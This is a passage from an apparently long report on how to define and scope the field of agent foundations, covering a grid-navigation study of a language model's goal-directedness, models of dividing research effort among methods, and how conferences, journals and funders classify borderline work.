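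The model chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. It made no mistakes on open grids, but only 66.6% of its moves in the mazes were optimal. Arghal and colleagues then rotated or reflected the grids, or swapped the start and goal positions. These changes don't affect the task's difficulty, and they made no significant difference to the model's performance. So the goal still predicted the model's behaviour when irrelevant details changed.

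The goal predicted the model's behaviour less well when the grid contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. Without the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

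A system may make a mistaken move because it isn't pursuing the goal or because it is wrong about where things are. To tell these apart, Arghal and colleagues trained a second, much smaller network to reconstruct the grid from the language model's internal activity. The second network identified about 70% of squares correctly. Its maps were blurry, but on average they placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions.

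Arghal and colleagues then checked the model's moves against these maps. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one, so many apparent failures to pursue the goal may have been reasonable attempts based on a poor map. Some matches must be coincidences, since there are only four possible moves. The figure was also lower in the mazes, at 37.4%.

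The study doesn't establish that the model uses these maps to choose its moves. When Arghal and colleagues altered the model's internal activity at a single layer, its behavior didn't change. Its choices changed only when they altered every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. They also tested only one model on one simple kind of task.

The result still matters for theory. MEG, the score from the mouse examples, depends on a description of the environment. A researcher who calculated it using the real grid would count a move that made sense given the system's inaccurate map as evidence against the goal. The experiment gives theorists a reason to define goal-directedness relative to what the system believes, and it suggests a way to estimate those beliefs. It is relevant to Altair's question of how having goals works, although he had said it was hard even to think of how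 experiments could be relevant to his work.

Another example is a 2025 study, cited by Arghal and colleagues, in which Tom Everitt and others measured language models' goal-directedness relative to their abilities at the task. They found that goal-directedness differed measurably from performance and carried over from one task to another.

Cole Wyeth offered Showell a prediction he had made from theory, that language models would, without extra training, be reasonably good at forecasting data from the mixture of programs that AIXI uses. He reports that they apparently are, but admits that the connection is very loose.

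An editor can therefore allow experiments without requiring them. An experiment should count if its result could change someone's answer to a leading question. The grid study qualifies, but a table ranking ten models by how quickly they cross a grid would not, since nobody's idea of a goal depends on which model comes first. METR's investigation probably wouldn't qualify either, because its purpose was to establish what happened in one incident, but a theorist's paper that used its findings could.

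### Whether the author has to be trying to align AI

The purpose-based definition would limit the field to research aimed at aligning AI. Altair shares this aim. sunwillrise asked why anyone in AI safety should give money or status to research that might be only "a cute branch of essentially-math". Altair replied that his goal was entirely to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, and that he meant to apply his research eventually.

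Yet he doesn't want this goal to define the field. In a comment on the 2023 dialogue, he compares agent foundations to climate science. Climate scientists very probably chose their subject because they want to reduce the harm from climate change. But day to day they try to understand the climate as a physical system, and it would be odd for a climate journal to reject a paper for having no clear use in reducing climate change.

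Altair describes this as two loops. In the outer loop, a researcher chooses a problem because the answer might help, and keeps checking whether that still seems true. In the inner loop, she just tries to work out how the thing she is studying behaves. Altair thinks agent foundations is historically linked to alignment and shares its motive, but that its technical questions are about agents.

The comparison with climate science is a good argument against judging papers by their usefulness, but it is less reassuring about where the research will lead. Climate scientists all study the same planet and can use measurements to find out when a model is wrong. Someone who studies agents in general can choose which agents to think about, and could spend ten years on a kind that nobody will ever build. She would not discover this through the inner loop, so her field relies more on the outer loop than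 climate science does.

Ammann said she had seen some people become absorbed in the puzzles of agency without a good way of connecting them to AI risk. Since some ways of studying agency are more relevant to alignment than others, she wanted alignment to guide the choice of questions, and she hoped for close contact between theory and applied work. MacDermott agreed, and suggested explaining the basic problems of alignment to researchers who arrive from other subjects. Gietelink Oldenziel wanted recruits who took alignment seriously, so that they wouldn't leave to make AI more capable.

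aysja worries about the opposite mistake. Many great scientists worked without a clear path to practical results, so aysja thinks it wrong to demand one from every project. Such demands would make sense once the field had firmer foundations. Before people know what they are talking about, too much emphasis on narrow, concrete problems could itself produce irrelevant theory. Another commenter, cousin_it, thinks the work has an interest of its own apart from AI risk.

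None of these people was writing rules for an editor, but their views suggest different decisions:

| Work | Purpose-based definition | Altair | Ammann and MacDermott | aysja and cousin_it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof about stable goals, by someone trying to align AI | Include | Include | Include | Include |
| The same proof, by a mathematician who is merely curious | Exclude | Include | Include, if alignment needs the answer | Include |
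| Open-ended puzzle about agency, with no known link to AI | Exclude | Include | Low priority | Include |
| Theory of what people value, for use in aligning AI | Include, if it treats people as agents | Leave to another field | Probably include | No clear view |

The second row shows the main fault of the purpose-based definition. Two identical proofs get different decisions because their authors had different aims, which a reviewer can't observe. Authors would soon learn to add a paragraph about AI risk to qualify. If dsj has the history right, a similar rule that admitted only work done to build better computers would have excluded Turing's 1936 paper, which founded computability theory.

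### Using purpose to set priorities

A reasonable compromise is to define the field by its main questions and use alignment to decide which work to support first. A proof that a mathematician wrote out of curiosity about those questions would then count as agent foundations. A funder who wants safer AI could still prefer another project without claiming that the proof was outside the field.

To rank two projects, the funder could ask what someone working on alignment would do differently if each succeeded. Suppose one project would show which kinds of further training change a model's goals, and the other would classify the possible goals of an immortal agent in an infinite world. The first result could affect how a company trains its next model. It is harder to name anyone who would act on the second. The question is somewhat unfair to early theory, since few people in 1936 could have said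 what they would do with a definition of computation. A funder persuaded by aysja might therefore set aside a fixed share of the budget, say a fifth, for work that seems promising but whose use nobody can yet explain.

Membership in the field matters even if purpose still decides who gets the money, because funders have different priorities and change them often, and researchers need a field that doesn't change with them. A reviewer can judge whether the mathematician's proof is correct, and a journal can publish it, even while three funders disagree about its value.

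Purpose can also influence which questions are on the list, which is closer to what Ammann proposed. People who want to align AI have more reason to ask how stable goals are than whether a thermostat should be called an agent. Once they have chosen a question, anyone's answer can count, including one from a person who has never thought about AI risk.

The compromise is hardest to apply to research that might do harm. An organiser could receive an excellent proof about planning that would mainly help companies build more capable agents. Alignment is a good reason not to give it a platform, but she should state that reason openly, since the proof would still be agent foundations.

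## Deciding how many methods to include

An organiser with a good list of leading questions still has to decide how many methods of answering them to include. Ammann's argument for several perspectives supports using more than one method, but it doesn't establish how many, or what a field of about thirty people loses by dividing them among methods. Philosophers of science have built simple mathematical models of divided research effort that help answer both questions. Critics have found serious faults in some of these models, so it matters which results have survived the criticism.

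### Kitcher's model of divided effort

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines a group of chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can take X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models out of toy parts. Everyone agrees that X-rays give a chemist a better chance, so they all use them, and they still haven't found the structure. In the story, only the toy models could have revealed it. Each chemist chose sensibly, but the community would have done better to put some people on the method everyone considered worse.

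To work out how many, Kitcher gives each method a return function, which is the chance that the method produces the answer if n people work on it. His simpler version is

pᵢ(n) = pᵢ(1 − e^(−kn))

Here pᵢ is the method's intrinsic promise, its chance of success with unlimited staff, and k measures how quickly it responds to extra people. The first few people add a lot and later ones add less. Kitcher assumes that the two methods never both succeed, so their chances can simply be added. With N people in total, the best number to put on the more promising method is

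n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

If the methods are equally promising, each should get half the researchers. If one is better, it should get more, but the community should still divide as long as ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN. Dividing therefore makes more sense when there are many researchers, when the methods respond quickly to effort, or when neither method is much better than the other. A small field has fewer researchers, so it has less reason to divide them.

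Some methods achieve little until enough people are working on them. For these Kitcher uses a different function:

pᵢ(n) = pᵢ(3n² − 2n³/kN) / k²N² for n < kN, and pᵢ(n) = pᵢ for larger n

In this version, k is the share of the field's members that a method needs to reach its full promise. If k is below a half, the field can fully staff both methods and should divide. If k is 1 or more, everyone should work on the better method. Suppose the methods have promises of 0.5 and 0.3, and each needs all 30 members of a field, so k is 1. Putting 20 people on the first and 10 on the second gives a total chance of about 0.45, compared with 0.5 if all 30 work on the first.

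Kitcher also considers rival theories, where the community doesn't know which one is true. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of the two theories. If everyone works on one theory, the community gains u₁ if it is true and loses u₁ if it is false. If people divide and one theory overcomes its problems while the other fails to, the dispute is settled and the community gains a smaller amount, u₂. Division is better when

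p·u₂ > (q₁ − q₂)u₁

where p is the chance that a true theory overcomes its problems when enough people work on it. For example, if the odds are 55 to 45 and settling the dispute is worth half as much as having backed the right theory from the start, the community should divide whenever p is above 0.2. Researchers who disagree about whether agency has a neat theory are in roughly this position.

### Getting researchers to divide themselves

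A community of truth-seekers can fail to divide because each member picks the best method. Kitcher compares them with chemists who only want to win a prize. If a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance of the prize, so a chemist on the first method, with n − 1 colleagues, will switch when

p₂(N − n + 1)/(N − n + 1) > p₁(n)/n

A researcher can have a better chance of winning the prize by joining a few people on a less promising method than by joining many on a more promising one. When the methods' chances of success rise quickly with effort, the prize-seekers settle at about n = p₁N/(p₁ + p₂), which can be close to the best division.

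This doesn't work for methods that need a critical mass of researchers. If everyone uses the first method, one person who switches to the second achieves almost nothing, so nobody switches. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory whose director can move several people at once. Similarly, a funder who wants a second method in agent foundations could pay for a small group in one place, since the same number of fellowships spread among people working alone might achieve very little.

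Michael Strevens applied a similar idea to scientific credit in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). Under the priority rule, the first person to make a discovery gets the credit, and even close competitors get little. Strevens explains the rule as a device for spreading effort across research programmes in a way that benefits society. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) objects that this defence assumes findings can be replicated, while the rule discourages people from replicating them. In theoretical work, the equivalent problem would be proofs that nobody checks. Rubin and Schneider (2020), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, add that the way news spreads through a community affects how the rule works and can put some people at a disadvantage.

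Viola (2015) argues in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* that institutions inside and outside science, and not only incentives, shape how researchers divide their work. That seems especially true of a field whose main conference has 35 places, where one organiser's decision can double the number of people using a method.

### An illustration with thirty researchers

In this invented example, a field has 30 researchers and one leading question. Method A has a 50% chance of being able to answer it, and method B has a 30% chance. If a method can answer the question, each person using it has a 10% chance of finding the answer. With n people, A therefore succeeds with probability 0.5(1 − 0.9ⁿ) and B with probability 0.3(1 − 0.9ⁿ). This is Kitcher's simpler function with k at about 0.105, except that the methods here are independent, so both might succeed.

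With all 30 people on A, the chance of an answer is 0.479. With 19 on A and 11 on B, the separate chances are 0.432 and 0.206, and the chance that at least one method succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.432)(1 − 0.206) ≈ 0.549

No other division does better. B is clearly the worse method, but moving 11 people to it adds seven percentage points, because the last 11 people on A were adding less than five.

Suppose the field included B by adopting a vague scope, and 10 of the 30 researchers ended up on work that can't answer the question. The best division of the other 20 is 14 and 6, which gives 0.472, slightly worse than the narrow field. If only nine people were diverted, the best division would give 0.482, slightly better than the narrow field. So in this example, a second method is worth including if the vague scope diverts at most nine people.

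That tolerance depends on B having a fairly good chance of being able to work. If the chance is 10% instead of 30%, the best division is 25 and 5, and the gain falls from seven percentage points to less than one, which diverting two people would cancel.

The relationship between the methods matters at least as much as their number:

| How the methods are related | Best division (A, B) | Chance of an answer |
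|---|---|---|
| At most one can work | 17, 13 | 0.640 |
| Independent | 19, 11 | 0.549 |
| B can work only if A can | 30, 0 | 0.479 |

In the last case, dividing the field 19 and 11 gives 0.460, so splitting now produces a small loss instead of a gain. B covers no possibility that A doesn't already cover. Methods that share an assumption, such as that preferences are consistent, may be in this position. When someone proposes a new method, the organiser should ask how it could succeed if the existing ones fail.

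The first row uses Kitcher's own assumption, under which his prize-seekers would settle into a split of 22 and 8. Their chance of finding an answer would be 0.622, a little below the best possible and far above the 0.479 for chemists who all choose A.

By the same calculation, if C and D are each as promising as B, and all four methods are independent, the best chance rises from 0.549 with two methods to 0.578 with three and 0.594 with four. The second method adds 7 percentage points, the third adds 2.9, and the fourth adds 1.5. Very little confusion or retraining would cancel the benefit of the fourth. For a field of this size, two or three well-staffed methods look better than ten with three people each.

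All of this assumes that people make progress quickly. If each person has a 2% chance of finding the answer instead of 10%, the overall chance of finding it is 0.227 with everyone on A and only 0.210 with people divided 19 and 11. The better method still has enough useful work left that nobody should leave it. The lower figure of 2% may be closer to the truth for agent foundations, where some questions have been open since 2014. A supporter of the narrow definition could fairly argue from this for concentrating people on one method.

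### How much researchers should hear from one another

Kitcher's chemists all know how promising each method is. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) covers the case where researchers have to find this out as they go and can get unlucky results.

He imagines four medical researchers comparing a new treatment with an established one. They put the probability that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. The two optimists try it and the other two don't. The new treatment is better, but by chance both trials go slightly against it. After the four share their results, even the most hopeful puts the probability at only 46%, so all of them use the old treatment. Nobody produces more evidence about the new one, so the mistake becomes permanent. If the most hopeful researcher had seen only her own result, she would still have put the probability at about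 56% and tried the new treatment again.

Zollman then ran 10,000 simulations for each setting, using a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. In one version, the simulated researchers sat in a ring and saw only their two neighbours' results. In another, everyone saw all the results. Researchers in the ring found the better treatment more often but took much longer. Zollman tested every possible network of up to six people and found broadly the same trade-off between accuracy and speed. When people are poorly connected, a run of unlucky results reaches only a few of them, so someone is still trying the unpopular option when its results improve. Poor connections also slow the spread of good results.

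This seems to count against the meetings that Ammann wanted between people with different methods. But *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) finds that poor communication helps only in a small range of cases. Zollman had given the old treatment a success rate of 50% and the new one 50.1%. With ten researchers and the same amount of data in each round, the ring lost its advantage once the better treatment succeeded 52.5% of the time. The ring's advantage was also small with 100 researchers and the original success rates. It reached the right answer in every run and the fully connected group in 99.12% of runs, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average and the connected group took 20.

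The advantage of the ring was largest when the community was small, data was scarce and the options were hard to tell apart. Agent foundations fits this description fairly well. A discouraging talk at its annual conference could reach nearly everyone who works on a method, and no new results might appear for years to correct it.

Even so, hiding results is a strange way to deal with a shortage of them. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest that communities should instead have some stubborn members who keep investigating both options, or should demand more evidence before abandoning one. A funder could arrange this by committing to support a group's work on a method for three years, even after a bad year. The group could then share its failures with everyone without being shut down for them.

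### Exploring a landscape of approaches

In much research, one group's discovery gives other groups something new to do, unlike the race to find a molecule's structure, which ends when somebody finds it. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) models this kind of research by representing a topic as a landscape. Each point is an approach, meaning a particular combination of question, instruments, methods of analysis and background theory. The point's height is the significance of what a scientist would learn by using that approach. Scientists start on the plain and can't see where the hills are.

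The simulated landscape was a grid of 101 by 101 squares with two hills. "Controls" climbed when they found a slope and ignored everyone else. "Followers" preferred squares that others had already visited, while "mavericks" avoided them. In 100 runs with ten followers each, no group found both peaks, whereas groups of ten controls found both in 95 of 100 runs. Mavericks did far better than either, and Weisberg and Muldoon reported that adding a few mavericks also made followers more productive. That result would be a good reason to invite some unconventional people to a conference.

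An inspection of the code overturned this result. *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015) reports that the controls stood still 98% of the time while on the plain. The program also let followers move to squares of equal height when it should have required greater height, so many of them stepped back and forth between two squares for the whole run. Mavericks had seemed to help mainly because they got followers out of this loop.

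Alexander and colleagues corrected the followers' rule and counted the two groups' discoveries separately. In 1,000 steps, 100 followers explored 23% of the significant squares without mavericks and 21% when 50 mavericks joined them, so the mavericks contributed only what they found themselves.

A mixture may still be useful. *The epistemic division of labor revisited* (Thoma, 2015) attributes the original results to implausible modelling choices, and presents another landscape model in which a mix of adventurous and cautious scientists helps under some conditions. *Value of cognitive diversity in science* (Pöyhönen, 2016) finds benefits only when the problem is difficult enough. According to *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* (2018), even small changes to the rules the simulated scientists follow can make an important difference. It would be unwise to base a conference programme on any one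 of these simulations.

Alexander and colleagues also distinguish between variety in what a community's members do and variety in how they choose what to do, a distinction that is useful even without a simulation. Two researchers who both look for the most promising neglected problem might end up using different methods, such as causal graphs and learning theory. Two others might both use causal graphs, one because the method is fashionable and the other to be contrary. Someone deciding which methods to include needs variety in what people do, and has no particular reason to recruit contrarians.

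Weisberg and Muldoon's assumptions about scope are more helpful than their results. In their models, one landscape should cover roughly the topic of a specialised conference or an advanced monograph, such as how young children engage in pretend play. "Agency" as a whole is probably too broad for one landscape, while "How stable are goals?" might be about right. The models also assume that everyone working on the topic would judge significance in nearly the same way. Such a community has already agreed on its questions, so the models can help to decide how many methods to use on a leading question, but not how many questions to have.

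### Tolerating methods and making them interact

In Kitcher's model, researchers using one method learn nothing from those using the other, so each method is a separate bet. The philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang argues in *Is Water H2O?* (2012) that spreading bets is only part of the case for pluralism. He distinguishes the benefits of tolerating several systems of knowledge from those of letting them interact. Toleration provides insurance if the favourite fails, and it lets different systems serve different purposes. Interaction allows people to combine systems, borrow results from a rival, or improve their own work under competition. Satellite navigation, for example, combines atomic clocks, which depend on quantum physics, with corrections from relativity.

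Chang and Kitcher both discuss phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed was released in burning. Kitcher thinks it was no bad thing that Joseph Priestley and a few others kept defending it after nearly everyone had accepted Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry. Chang goes further and argues that chemists abandoned phlogiston too early.

An organiser can get the benefits of toleration just by admitting people who use each method, but the benefits of interaction also require those people to understand one another, which takes time away from research. If this took a tenth of everybody's time in the illustration, the field would have the equivalent of 27 researchers, and the best division would give 0.531 instead of 0.549. Interaction would have to add about two percentage points to make up for the lost time.

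That seems a reasonable tradeoff for agent foundations. Comparing the toy mice exposed a mistake that people might have missed if they had kept the methods apart. But the number of pairs to discuss grows faster than the number of methods, from one pair with two methods to six with four and 45 with ten. Researchers who want their methods to interact therefore have to include fewer of them than researchers who are content to let them coexist.

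### What the models leave out

Kitcher defends known probabilities as an idealisation of the rough judgments that scientists already make. Agent foundations lacks even the rough judgments. Dewey and MIRI's researchers, for instance, were far apart on HRAD's prospects. The argument for concentrating on one method relied on knowing which method to choose, so this ignorance is itself a reason to divide researchers between methods. In the pessimistic case, each person has only a 2% chance of finding the answer. If nobody can say which of two methods is better, and each has a 50% chance of being able to work, then putting 15 people on each gives a 0.244 chance of success, compared with 0.227 for putting all 30 on one.

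Researchers are also interchangeable in these models. Kitcher mentions only briefly that retraining might be difficult, and Weisberg and Muldoon's scientists can try a new approach without penalty. Suppose the field in the illustration had a five-year programme and the 11 people assigned to B needed a year to learn it. They would do the work of 8.8 people, and the chance of an answer would fall from 0.549 to 0.535. That is still much better than leaving everyone on A, but the loss would matter with more methods or longer training. Recruits who already know B would not need this training, but they would need time to learn the questions.

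Kitcher also assumes that people can tell whether an answer is correct. This is reasonable for the structure of a molecule. But two researchers on agency could each propose a definition of a goal and have no agreed way to choose between them, so the field might have a correct answer without knowing it. In that case, a second method can help check the first, a benefit that Kitcher's formula leaves out.

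A method can also improve the question itself, as the causal test for agents did. Kitcher's model leaves this out, since a method that fails to answer the original question contributes nothing. In Weisberg and Muldoon's landscape, the significance of each approach is fixed, so the simulated scientists can't discover that they have all been pursuing the wrong question. Both models therefore underestimate the value of variety, though nobody knows by how much.

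### Whether AI assistance makes parallel approaches cheaper

AI models can now do some of the mathematics in theoretical research, which could affect the decision about how many methods to include. In March 2026, a user of an online forum asked about this work in *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, hoping that AI models could search for insights as well as prove theorems.

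One researcher replied that a colleague tried to delegate something to a language model at least once a day. The models worked best as "Google Search Plus Plus", finding a known fact relevant to the problem. They occasionally completed a technically dense but conceptually simple proof, and they often wrote useful code. For anything new they were "almost always useless", because they strung together relevant-sounding words that made no sense. In a later exchange about two newer models, Fable and Sol, the verdict was that they were better at what earlier models already did fairly well, but that it was too early to judge the rest.

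That is the experience of one small team, and stronger models have appeared since. People are using them. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), for example, a post about people who end up in bad equilibria with their future selves, acknowledges "substantial AI assistance" with its mathematics. Neither source measures how much time anyone saved.

If AI models mostly find and combine known results, they should make it easier to try an unfamiliar method. A decision theorist who wants to use causal graphs can ask a model whether a theorem already exists instead of spending a month looking for it. This favours a broader field, because researchers can retrain with less effort and a method needs fewer people before it becomes productive.

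AI assistance will probably help some methods more than others, since a model has more to find when a method has a large literature. The illustration suggests that people should then move away from the method where AI helps most. Suppose AI assistance makes each person on A as productive as two and does nothing for B. The best division changes from 19 on A and 11 on B to 15 on each, and the chance of an answer rises to 0.603. Fewer people are now needed to achieve most of what is possible with A, so more can work on B. This wouldn't hold if A were still far from its limit, as in the case where each person has only a 2% chance.

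AI assistance does less to reduce the effort groups spend understanding each other's work. If every group produces twice as many proofs, the other groups have twice as much to read, and someone still has to judge whether a theorem about one formalism is relevant to the question they share. An organiser who expects AI to do more of the proving could reasonably give some of her 35 places to people who know two methods well enough to make that judgment.

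## Applying a definition to conferences, papers and people

People who run conferences, journals and courses on agent foundations rarely publish a definition of the field. They do publish lists of topics, from which readers can usually guess the definition they had in mind.

### Two lists for one conference series

The programme for *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU* listed 17 possible topics, most of them particular problems. They included logical counterfactuals (what would have followed if a mathematical fact had been false) and acausal trade (in which agents that can't communicate cooperate by predicting each other). By a rough count, 13 of the 17 fit under the four headings of "Embedded Agency". The exceptions are natural abstractions, abstraction boundaries, game theory, and infra-Bayesian learning theory, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel devised for agents whose hypotheses may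 all be false.

For 2026, Iliad announced only six headings: decision theory, learning theory, abstractions and world models, causality, logical induction, and bounded optimality. These are different kinds of thing. Decision theory and learning theory are whole subjects with their own methods, while logical induction is a single theory. Bounded optimality is closer to a question, roughly how well an agent can do with the computing power it has. Causality is a set of tools that epidemiologists also use.

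The 2026 headings are broader than the 2025 ones, but they don't cover everything on the old list. Game theory, for example, no longer has an entry. Someone with a proof about whether an agent keeps its goals could have entered it under "reflective stability" in 2025, but in 2026 would have had to enter it under its method, perhaps as decision theory. The causal test for agents fits the 2026 list easily but had no obvious place on the 2025 one.

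The organisers probably didn't intend to turn any of this work away, but applicants have little else to go on when deciding whether to apply. Iliad also describes the 2026 conference as "fundamental, mathematical research into agency", which defines the field partly by its methods. A biologist who has careful observations but no theorems could reasonably conclude that the conference isn't for her.

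### The tracks at ILIAD

Iliad's larger conference, ILIAD, covers the mathematics of alignment in general. The notice for the first ILIAD, in 2024, lists five workshop tracks and describes them in quite different ways.

It describes agent foundations by what its researchers want to understand and the tools they use, and it describes two other tracks by their mathematics. Computational mechanics is a framework for studying complex systems through how they process information. Singular learning theory uses algebraic geometry and statistical mechanics to study how a neural network's error changes with its weights, known as its loss landscape. Causal incentives is "a collection of researchers", led at the conference by Tom Everitt, who use causal models to understand agents. The remaining track, "How It All Fits Together", was about the bigger picture.

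Going by these descriptions, the agent foundations and causal incentives tracks had the same subject. They were separate because different people worked on them with different tools. Under a question-based definition, they would have been one track.

The separation probably did little harm, because ILIAD is an unconference where participants can propose their own sessions and attend any track or none. Someone in the wrong track can switch to another, which isn't an option for someone rejected from a conference with 35 places. A track also needs a leader, and the natural leaders already have named groups.

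Iliad planned a conference of 150 to 200 people for August 2026 and again listed agent foundations and causal incentives as separate topics. It added scalable oversight (supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check) and debate (having two AI systems argue so that a person can judge between them). These additions widen the range of alignment research ILIAD covers, but not the scope of agent foundations.

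### Editors who ask where else a paper could go

After the 2024 conference, the organisers published nine workshop papers as the first issue of a journal. *Proceedings of ILIAD* (ILIAD, 2025) describes what went well and badly, and a reader asked whether three possible papers would be in scope. One combined game theory with percolation theory, the mathematics of how connections spread through a network. Another would look for agency in large social systems, drawing on the biologist Michael Levin's work on "diverse intelligence". The third was a taxonomy of what existing fields mean by "agent".

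The editors replied that they ask whether a topic is worth studying and whether any other venue could review it substantially better. All three papers sounded fine to them. They would generally decline work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, because good journals already accept it.

This rule fills gaps in academic publishing rather than defining a subject. It has the same weakness as the "uncrowded" test in MIRI's original agenda. If someone founded an excellent journal for the game theory of complex systems, the Proceedings would have to turn away the percolation paper, even though the paper hadn't changed. A study of how a network represents its goal could be much closer to agent foundations and still be rejected. The rule makes sense for editors whose scarcest resource is reviewers' time, but a course designer can't use it to decide what to teach.

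The Alignment Journal, a successor to the Proceedings, defines its scope by its purpose, which is to help people design a superintelligent AI that is aligned with human values. It also has a useful rule that a paper's main claim should still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark were deleted.

The theorem that competent agents contain world models easily meets the definition, while a ranking of ten models does not. The study of a language model crossing a grid is harder to judge. Its percentages would mean little without that model, but its best idea, that researchers should judge a system's moves by the system's own map, would still hold. The editors welcome experiments that test a claim of this kind, so they might review the study if that idea were its main claim and the percentages were presented as evidence.

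The Proceedings' editors said they would love to see a taxonomy of definitions of "agent", but the Alignment Journal rejects surveys "without deep synthesis" before review. To reach review there, the taxonomy would have to show how the definitions are related as well as collect them.

A reader of the Alignment Journal's launch announcement asked why its founders had chosen the label "AI alignment" when their scope looked more like theoretical AI safety. Some of this reader's own research is about which AI systems are safe, whatever their values, because they don't pursue goals without restraint. That research is plainly about agents, but someone who took "alignment" literally might leave it out.

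Another reader asked whether the journal would take very abstract philosophy. One of the people behind the journal suggested compiling a list of papers that showed what the journal should include, and the reader nominated Eliezer Yudkowsky's paper on timeless decision theory. Such a list would help any editor, since authors can compare their work with an example more easily than with an adjective like "foundational".

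### How a survey and a funder sort the same work

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorts about 800 links into research agendas. Work can form an agenda because of similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators", so the review uses several kinds of definition at once.

Some topics are classified in surprising places. Tiling agents, the study of how an agent could trust a successor that reasons as it does, has a separate entry next to agent foundations, although it was central to MIRI's original agenda. Singular learning theory is listed under interpretability, and game theory is mostly in a separate part on multi-agent systems. Causal incentives has no entry in the theory section but appears as the name of a Google DeepMind team.

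The review sometimes lists similar papers under different categories. "Off-switching not guaranteed" and "The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game" both concern the off-switch game, a simple model of whether a machine would let a person turn it off. The review lists the first under agent foundations and the second under theories of corrigibility (a system's willingness to accept correction). The experiment by Everitt and others on whether language models pursue goals is listed under capability evaluations.

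Counting papers therefore gives a very uncertain estimate of the field's size. The broader count of 26 papers from the review's theory section rises to 40 if we add the 4 papers on tiling agents and the 10 on the theory of corrigible behaviour.

Arb Research's review is useful for finding research but is a poor authority on where a field ends. Arb spent only about two hours on each entry and describes its classification as specific to that year. A reader from AE Studio also pointed out that the review gave non-existent titles to all three of the company's listed papers.

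A funder can avoid some of these difficulties by sorting proposals by academic discipline. UK AISI's Alignment Project has a research area for learning theory, so a learning theorist with an idea about how goals form can apply under a name her department uses, without deciding whether she works on agent foundations. But if a logician proposes to study the same question under another heading, someone at the funder has to notice that the two proposals are related.

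### Nine borderline cases

We need specific questions to test the question-based definition on cases. Of the three below, two slightly expand questions from earlier in this report, and the third covers most of embedded agency.

1. How stable are a system's goals when it learns, alters itself or deals with other agents?
2. What features of a system allow an observer to predict its behaviour in new circumstances from its goal?
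3. How should an agent reason and choose when it is part of the world it is reasoning about?

The table applies the three definitions to individual pieces of work, most of them invented, because editors accept or reject individual pieces, not whole fields such as game theory.

| Piece of work | Narrow definition | Question-based definition | Purpose-based definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular learning theory: a theorem about which solutions training favours | No. It comes from statistics | No. It isn't about goals or choices | No. It may help alignment, but it is about networks in general, not agents |
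| Causal incentives: a rule for when an agent gains by influencing something | Doubtful. The tools are different, but MIRI asked about incentives to press a shutdown button | Yes. Incentives connect a goal to behaviour (question 2) | Yes, if the authors want to align AI |
| Shard theory: an account of how training produces several competing drives | No. It starts from training, not ideal reasoning | Yes. It concerns which goals last, and when each one guides behaviour (1 and 2) | Yes. Its supporters developed it for alignment |
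| Interpretability: a method for finding a network's goal from its internal activity | No. MIRI's agenda wasn't about inspecting trained networks | Yes, if the goal predicts new behaviour (2) | Doubtful. The aim fits, but most of the work is experimental |
| Cooperative game theory: a theorem about how allies should divide their gains | No. It has a separate origin in economics | No. It takes the players and their goals as given | No, if an economist proved it out of curiosity |
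| Biological collectives: a model of when cells act as one organism | No. It has a separate origin in biology | Yes. It shows when a goal of the whole predicts behaviour (2) | No, unless the biologist has AI in mind |
| Newcomb's problem: a philosopher's argument for taking both boxes | Doubtful. MIRI worked on the problem, but philosophers began earlier | Yes. The agent's world contains a prediction of its choice (3) | No. The philosopher isn't trying to align AI |
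| Engineering theory: a proof that a group of AI agents reaches an equilibrium | No. It continues work in control and game theory | No. A stable outcome doesn't show that the agents' goals are stable | Doubtful. Reliable behaviour is only part of alignment |
| Infra-Bayesian learning: a limit on the losses of an agent whose hypotheses are all false | Yes. A former MIRI research associate is continuing work on one of its problems | Yes. An agent smaller than its world often lacks a true hypothesis (3) | Yes. Kosoy's agenda is meant to align AI |

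The narrow definition clearly includes one of the nine cases, the purpose-based definition three and the question-based definition six. These totals depend on the choice of cases and on the exact questions. Without question 3, the work on Newcomb's problem and infra-Bayesian learning would no longer qualify, and the question-based definition would include four.

The verdict on singular learning theory applies only to the theorem in the table. The theory's main quantity, the local learning coefficient, measures roughly how much a network's weights can change without making the network much worse. Suppose a paper showed that a sudden change in this coefficient marks the moment in training when a system replaces one goal with another. That paper would belong in the field because it would help answer the question about stable goals, even though it used the same mathematics.

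According to Lang and colleagues, computational mechanics identifies the internal states that a system should have if it predicts a random process as well as possible. A weather forecaster can have such states without pursuing a goal, so a paper about forecasting alone would fall outside agent foundations. A paper would qualify if it found these states in an agent and used them to explain the agent's choices.

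Newcomb's problem is the strangest exclusion under the purpose-based definition. You can take a closed box alone, or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. If you treat your choice as evidence about the prediction, you expect $990,000 from taking only the closed box and $11,000 from taking both. But the predictor has already acted, and taking both gives you $1,000 more whatever is in the closed box.

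MIRI's case of a program playing against its own copy raises the same difficulty. A philosopher who solved that case would have answered part of question 3, and it would be odd for a journal on agent foundations to reject her answer because she had never thought about AI. The narrow definition isn't much better, since an editor would have to decide whether she was continuing MIRI's work or the much older academic discussion.

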